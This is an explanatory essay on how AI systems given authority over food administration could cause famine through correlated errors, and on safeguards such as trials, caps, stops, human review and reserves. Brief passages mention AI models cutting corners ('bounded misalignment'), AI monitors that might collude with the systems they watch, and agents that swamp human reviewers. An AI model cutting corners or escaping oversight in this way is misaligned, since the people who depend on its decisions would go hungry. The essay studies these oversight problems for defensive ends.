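Some people expect AI to do its worst damage through many smaller failures. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak considers several ways advanced AI could turn out very badly, including misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. If it does, he guesses the cause will be a "hot mess", a combination of factors with no single event to blame. He compares this to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

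In one of Barak's scenarios, job losses turn Americans against AI, and the government restricts new models after terrorists use AI in an attack. The United States and China then develop AI in secret until one of them is tempted to strike first. Barak says safety incidents that are not catastrophic in themselves could also contribute to such a scenario. A series of wrongly refused benefits or bad food allocations could add to the distrust he describes.

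Failures can combine within a food supply too. Suppose a famine requires the harvest forecast, the transport network and the relief office all to fail in the same year, and each fails one year in ten. If the failures are independent, all three coincide once in 1,000 years. But if drought strikes one year in ten and gives each of the three a 50% chance of failing, while each fails less often in other years so that its average stays at one in ten, all three fail together about once in 80 years.

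Barak is guessing what a bad outcome would look like if it happened. He calls himself an optimist and thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, so his essay gives little reason to think mass death from bad administration is probable.

Barak also describes the failures of current models as "bounded misalignment", in which models may misread a task or cut corners but do not secretly pursue unrelated goals. He thinks such failures could still be extremely harmful when stakes are high. He is hopeful that AI monitors can catch many of them, because the monitors would not conspire with the systems they watch. But honest monitors can still share blind spots, and Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

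### Reasons to think it unlikely

One argument is that people can see incompetence and correct it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that runs a power grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of two towns. The system does not try to gain more power or stop people from removing it, so it lacks the behaviour described in that report as most dangerous to humanity's survival. Engineers could repair it after the first storm. Shah and colleagues are similarly confident in ordinary safety engineering.

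The best reply is that some errors take much longer to notice than others. A town notices a blackout within seconds, but a bad grain forecast can stay hidden until spring. Even a visible fault may persist, as Robodebt's did for years. Defenders of the argument can answer that most of Robodebt's victims survived, and that officials act faster when people are dying, as donors did in Malawi once they had a survey they trusted. That seems right if the government cares about the people affected and can still reach them.

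Another argument is that incompetence will disappear as AI becomes more capable. Shah and colleagues point out that the best chess program has an expected score of 98.8% against the strongest human player in history. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models in one family made fewer errors overall and improved fastest on the hardest questions.

But governments are likely to give better systems more authority. Suppose a system runs ten districts, each with a 4% chance of failure a year, and the government then extends an improved version with a 1% failure rate to all 100 districts. The failure rate falls by three-quarters, but the expected number of failed districts rises from 0.4 to 1 a year, and a shared error could now affect all 100. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that better models may also make more similar errors.

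Hägele and colleagues think that greater scale alone is unlikely to eliminate erratic errors on hard tasks. They found that averaging a model's repeated answers made its errors less erratic, and such errors also matter less when they are spread over many districts. But averaging over districts does not protect a single national decision, such as how much grain to export.

The strongest argument for delegation is that AI systems should be compared with human administrators, who have caused enormous famines. If officials have a 2% chance of causing a famine each year and an AI system has a 1% chance of causing an equally deadly one, refusing to delegate leads to more deaths on average.

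Whether an AI system's errors lead to mass death depends partly on whom it replaces. If 100 district offices each have a 2% chance of failing independently each year, two fail in an average year, and the other districts can send them food. Replacing the offices with one AI system that has a 1% annual chance of failing everywhere at once would halve the average number of failures, but it could still increase deaths because no district would be left to help the others. If the system instead replaces a small central committee, like the one that set China's grain quotas, errors already affected many districts at once. A more accurate system would be an improvement, provided that people could correct it as quickly as they could correct the committee.

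### What the experts surveyed think

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risk between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts could see one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. They rated 24 risks, including a "lack of capability or robustness", meaning that AI systems fail to perform reliably under varying conditions.

The experts did not consider that risk among the five most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. Still, on average they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps against it.

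The 5% figure covers more than mass death from incompetent administration. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to rights, democracy or privacy. The capability category also includes AI that has no delegated authority. Even AI that exposes users to toxic content was given at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, which suggests that the probabilities are too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part.

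The rankings are probably more informative, but the study divides incompetent administration among several categories. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes trusting AI in critical situations where it is unsuitable, ranked eighth among experts' main concerns but only twentieth for severity. "Competitive dynamics", which includes the rush to deploy error-prone systems, was among the five most severe risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe by 2030 without further action against it.

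## Which safeguards limit the damage

A ministry can guard against bad decisions before it gives an AI system authority, while the system is acting, or after something has gone wrong. Problems caught early usually do less harm because the ministry can fix them before anyone goes hungry. But early safeguards only catch problems that someone thought to test for, so the ministry also needs later ones.

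### Before the system gets authority

The cheapest check is to run the system on past cases whose outcomes the ministry already knows. The results can mislead if the system is a language model, because a model whose training data covered a past drought may reproduce that year's harvest figures instead of forecasting them. The ministry should therefore test a language model on harvests that came after its training ended.

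A *parallel trial* avoids this problem. The system and the officials decide the same new cases, but only the officials' decisions take effect. The trial has to be longer to rule out rarer errors. If the system's true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/e. To be fairly sure that the system is wrong less than 1% of the time, the ministry needs about 300 cases without an error, and to be equally sure that it is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, about 3,000.

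A welfare office might decide 3,000 claims in a week. The grain ministry gets 1,000 district forecasts a year, and one drought can make many of them wrong at once. If the forecast errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the 1,000 forecasts provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The ministry also pays for both the system and the officials during the trial, and if the system is better, people live with the officials' worse decisions until the trial ends.

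The ministry can then extend the system's authority in stages, from ten districts to 100 and then to all 1,000, if the system meets a target set in advance. Choosing the early districts at random lets the ministry compare them with the rest, which is how economists found that Jharkhand's fingerprint checks had cut some households' rations. But a stage without a bad harvest shows little about how the system would handle one. Few ministers would wait five years for a bad harvest, and if one harvest in five is poor, there is about a one in three chance that five years would pass without one.

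Authority should also depend on how easily someone could undo a mistake. The grain law might set these limits:

| Action | Time needed to undo it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a quota | None | The system |
| Move grain between stores in one district | Days | The system |
| Order a district to deliver grain | Weeks | The system up to a limit, an official above it |
| Export grain | Three months, to import a replacement | An official |

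Caputo suggests a similar limit for AI companies that let an AI decide where to look for safety problems. A person would have to approve any huge shift in resources. Such limits can fail because many small orders, each reversible on its own, can together do irreversible harm. The ministry can send back one week's deliveries, but it can't send back a whole autumn's after people in the cities have eaten the food.

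### Caps and automatic stops

A cap limits the damage a system can do before someone notices a mistake:

largest loss = daily cap × days until someone stops the system

Suppose the ministry could replace 60,000 tonnes of grain in time to prevent hunger, and needs 30 days to notice and stop a bad allocation. It should then let the system take no more than 2,000 tonnes a day out of the districts. A spending cap also limited the worst losses in the beer game that Long and colleagues ran with AI agents.

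The cap has to apply to the total, since a limit of 100 tonnes per order achieves little if the system can send 1,000 orders. It also has to block any action that would exceed it, which Knight Capital's US$2 million limit did not do. Caps do the most harm in an emergency, when a flooded region might need 10,000 tonnes in a day. The ministry could reduce this harm by setting a tight cap on taking grain from districts and a loose one on sending them relief.

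An automatic stop halts the system when something looks wrong, for example when maize prices rise by a third in a month or a district stops sending data. The ministry has to decide beforehand what happens after a stop. Halting exports is fairly safe, but halting a ration system would leave people without rations, so that system should go back to the last list of recipients known to be sound.

A stop can also cause panic if people expect it. In January 2016 China introduced a stop that ended stock trading for the day if share prices fell by 7%. It ended trading on two of the first four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before it took effect. Regulators then suspended it. Grain traders who expected a stop might similarly rush to buy before it took effect.

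### Handing over when confidence is low

Another safeguard is to let a system act only when its confidence is above a set threshold, and to have it pass the remaining cases to officials. This requires confidence scores that reliably separate correct decisions from wrong ones, which many current agents lack.

Training may help. In October 2026, Hathidara trained a small agent to predict its own failure in a text game about household chores. At every step, the agent stated its confidence, c, that it would eventually finish the task. Training then gave it a reward of:

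1 − (c − Y)²

Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. This reward reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the game.

Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 6% at every step would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

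Discrimination improved less. Of the early steps in which the agent was most confident, 49% led to success before training and between 56% and 66% did afterwards. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although there were some early signs of that ability in a second game. Its most confident predictions were still too high. A grain system with these limits might hand over the districts that are always hard to forecast but miss a bad forecast in a district that is usually easy. The agent was also far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

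Handing hard cases to officials can fail even if the system correctly identifies the cases it can't handle, because hard cases tend to arrive together. Officials who can handle 50 difficult districts a year might receive 600 in a drought.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Governments rely on human review more than any other safeguard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three versions. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person *over the loop* sets the goals and reviews overall results. An official who signs 1,000 quotas a day is formally in the loop but has little time to review each one.

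Even reviewers with enough time are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers measure it by giving people advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong.

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant they could choose to consult. PsyPost reports that in the first of three experiments, those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access to the assistant made people more confident, even when it was wrong. Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle did not remove the effect.

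Professionals are also susceptible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Who received the advice | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
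| Shaw and Nave's participants (46% without AI) | 71% | 31% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |

AI training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered sound suggestions scored 84.9%, while those offered suggestions with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the loss in those cases was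 about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

Reviewers can also make things worse by changing correct decisions. Suppose a system is right in a share a of cases, and its reviewers fix a share c of its errors but spoil a share m of its correct decisions. Review then improves accuracy only if:

(1 − a) × c > a × m

If the system is right 99% of the time and reviewers fix half its errors, the reviewers do more harm than good once they overturn more than about 0.5% of its correct decisions. This calculation counts every mistake equally, but a reviewer who overturns ten small correct decisions and prevents one famine is well worth having.

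In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to fix its errors when this took extra effort. A ministry therefore discourages the corrections it needs if it requires officials to justify in writing any change to a suggested quota. Explanations from the AI are not a reliable remedy, since they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

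Errors that cause no visible failure are especially hard to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They readily spotted faulty code when it failed a test, but often missed faults that passed the tests, while remaining highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have revealed the fault. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user said they checked a system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A bad grain forecast is hard to catch for the same reason, because nothing visibly fails in the autumn.

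Experts seem less prone to automation bias when doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 3.9% of cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed incorrect AI advice in a way that counted as automation bias, compared with 9.0% of the general public. The radiologists are an exception, though their results may partly reflect the ten correct suggestions they saw first.

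Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a tool that scored defendants' risk, then drifted back towards their old habits. Officials who often disagree with a system are therefore not necessarily reviewing its advice carefully.

### Making review work

One improvement is to have officials write down their own estimate before they see the system's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own. This takes time, so the ministry might do it only for the largest quotas and a random sample of the others.

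The ministry can also test its reviewers. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. If the ministry planted 20 wrong quotas among 1,000 and officials caught five, they would be catching about a quarter of such errors. If they also found ten real errors, about 30 more probably got through. The estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

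Good review takes a lot of staff time, and the amount needed depends on more than a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. Over a million decisions, that difference is 96,000 reviews, which at 20 minutes each would take 32,000 hours, or roughly the yearly work of 19 officials.

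Some agencies say they cannot afford this. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He would let AI agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and a minimal role, and if the agency had:

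- a very good framework for managing risk
- an analysis of its networks
- a buffer zone separating its internal network from outside ones

He also wanted continuous monitoring of the networks and tools. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the giver remains responsible.

Giving an agent minimal privileges would limit the harm from its mistakes as well as from an attack. But most of Rojas's conditions concern computer security. An agent could stay within its permissions on a well-monitored network and still misjudge a harvest, so a department that removed its reviewers would also need another way to check the agent's decisions.

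### How automation erodes skill

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they no longer practise, and few can concentrate for long on a screen where almost nothing happens. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases with little preparation.

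Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make human review less reliable. Agents produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, and ask for permission so often that people start approving requests without checking them, a problem known as approval fatigue. People who rely on AI for long periods may also lose the judgement they need to assess it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotating them between jobs, adding deliberate pauses at important decisions and giving staff regular practice at the work itself.

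Laws often assume that people can oversee AI systems effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers under the EU's AI Act are supposed to notice anomalies, guard against automation bias, interpret the system's output and override it when necessary, but such frameworks include little about whether people can realistically do all this. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and argued in 2022 that people generally cannot provide the oversight required. In his view, the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable and shift blame from the agency that chose the system to the official who operates it.

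Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adopting the system. The grain ministry could gather that evidence in its parallel trial by testing the system and its reviewers together. These requirements would delay some useful systems and prevent others from being adopted.

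### Finding and correcting errors

The ministry needs a way to detect hunger that does not rely on the AI or on officials whose careers depend on the result. A survey of randomly chosen households can provide one. By weighing and measuring the children of 900 families, surveyors could estimate a malnutrition rate of 15% to within 3 or 4 percentage points, even if families in the same village tend to resemble one another. That would be precise enough to detect a doubling of the rate like Malawi's. The surveyors should report to a statistics office, not the food ministry, and publish their results on a fixed date.

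A survey still fails if it starts too late, and one that tracks children's weight can detect a food shortage only after it has begun, when children lose weight. Market prices can give an earlier warning. The measurements also have to be independent. Those of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in Malawi were not, because they relied on the agriculture ministry's cassava figures.

Appeals correct individual mistakes, but a family may go hungry while it waits for a ruling. The government can avoid this by suspending the decision until it has heard the appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the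 risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government.

Suppose a system refuses rations to 1,000 families, of whom 150 are entitled to them. All of them appeal, and the appeals take three months. Suspending the refusals during the appeals saves the entitled families 450 monthly rations but gives 2,550 to families who do not qualify. Suspension is worthwhile if a missed ration harms an entitled family more than about six times as much as a wasted ration harms the state, which seems likely when the family would otherwise go hungry.

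Suspending orders during an appeal would not work as well for grain quotas, because every district would have a reason to appeal and the cities would get nothing. The law could instead let a district keep enough grain to survive on until someone has checked its harvest.

Appeals also do little for people who never make one, as Robodebt's victims found. A better rule would suspend the method for everyone once appeals show a pattern of errors. For example, if 20 of the first 100 appeals against a type of decision succeeded, the office would have to stop making such decisions until it found out why.

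A free press can publicize errors that an agency would prefer to settle quietly, which is part of why Sen expected democracies to prevent famine. Reporters need records to compare, especially if a language model gives everyone a different explanation, so the ministry could publish its appeal results and a random sample of decisions with the names removed. Publishing these records carries some risk to privacy, and news of a shortage can push up prices.

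Finally, someone has to be able to do the work if the ministry switches the system off. Officials could allocate grain by hand in a randomly chosen tenth of districts every year. This would keep them in practice, give the ministry a fresh comparison between people and the system, and prevent a fault in the system from affecting every district. The ministry would have to pay for staff it seems not to need, and might get worse decisions in those districts. A tenth of the old workforce also could not immediately run the whole country, so the ministry would need trained people it could call back, and their salaries would be an obvious target in the next round of cuts.

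### Reserves and late changes to quotas

A reserve can prevent hunger even if nobody has found the error. In the earlier example of two farming regions and a city, a poor harvest of 200 tons and a fixed quota of 106 left region A with 94 tons when it needed 100. Either of two small changes would prevent the shortfall:

- A local reserve: 94 + 6 = 100 tons
- A quota cut by 6 tons after the harvest: 200 − (106 − 6) = 100 tons

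The city could spare the 6 tons, and cutting the quota requires no storage, but someone has to measure the harvest accurately and quickly. A 3% error in measuring 200 tons is 6 tons, as much as the whole shortfall. The ministry should therefore cut the quota by more than its best estimate suggests or keep a reserve as well. It should also measure the crop by harvesting and weighing small plots chosen at random, since farmers would gain from underreporting.

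The reserve works without a forecast, but only if the grain is in region A and someone there has permission to release it. A good harvest leaves A with 144 tons, so it could easily refill the six-ton store. However, some grain spoils, and the store would be empty in a second consecutive poor year. It would also be far too small if the harvest fell by 30%, which would leave A about 31 tons short.

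Governments can also waste a reserve. Malawi sold most of its grain before the shortage, and China kept millions of tonnes in storage while people starved. A rule could reduce both risks by setting a minimum stock and letting local officials release grain when food prices reach a set level. An AI administrator should not be able to change that rule, since a forecast of a good harvest would be its most likely reason for selling the grain.

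### India's Famine Codes

British India set out such triggers in its Famine Codes. After the famine of 1876–78, a commission recommended written rules for relief, and the government issued a model code in 1883 that the provinces adapted. The codes required local officials to watch for signs of distress, such as rising grain prices and unusual migration. Under the codes, people who could work got paid jobs on projects such as roads and reservoirs, and those who could not received food or money.

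If officials were unsure whether people were in need, they could open *test works*, which offered hard labour for a low wage. A large turnout showed that many people had no better way to get food. Officials could therefore measure need without a harvest forecast, but the test required hungry people to do heavy work and missed those too weak to attend.

The codes did not always prevent mass death. Famines at the end of the 1890s killed very many people, and during the 1943 famine Bengal's government never declared one. Independent India had more success with similar methods. During a severe drought in Maharashtra in the early 1970s, relief works employed nearly five million people at their peak, and the state avoided a major famine.

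Written triggers for famine relief would suit a country with an AI administrator because officials could start relief without first proving the system wrong. Triggers fail if a government can decline to declare a famine, so the law should require local relief to begin when prices or attendance at test works pass a set level. False alarms would lead to some unnecessary relief.

### Early warning and FEWS NET

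The US foreign aid agency, USAID, created FEWS NET in 1985 after famines in East and West Africa, according to USGS's *Early Warning System for Food Security*. FEWS NET's analysts combine satellite images, crop reports and market data, and often predict major crises up to nine months ahead, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). That is enough time to ship food. In 2024 its data helped USAID choose where to drop food in Sudan's Nuba Mountains.

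The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) cost about $64 million a year, while the United States spent $15 billion a year on humanitarian aid, according to Michigan Public (2025). It went offline in early 2025, when President Trump froze foreign aid. One humanitarian official told Devex that it had no alternative. The website returned at the end of June, and the State Department took over the programme on 1 July. Reporting on all the countries it had covered was due to resume that October, according to NPR (2025).

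Gaps appeared again in summer 2026, when FEWS NET stopped updating its reports on Somalia and left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a regular briefing in August. The US government had cut aid to all three. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, told NPR that continued reporting would have documented "the damage of their own decisions". The State Department said coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. On 31 August it promised to resume reporting on the three countries in September.

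The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed system for measuring hunger, was a second source that kept the crisis visible. IPC's *SOMALIA* reported that nearly 5.1 million Somalis faced high levels of food insecurity between July and September 2026, and warned of a risk of famine among displaced people in Baidoa. By late November that risk had receded, but 5.3 million people across the country were still short of food, according to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026).

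FEWS NET's interruptions show why a country should not rely on a single warning system, particularly one controlled by a government that its warnings might embarrass. But a second warning system does not ensure that people get food. Aid to Somalia rose between April and June 2026 but reached only 12% of the people in crisis, according to ARY News' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026). Konyndyk told NPR that US funding had once helped the World Food Programme feed about two million Somalis a month. By August 2026 the programme was feeding 350,000, on half rations.
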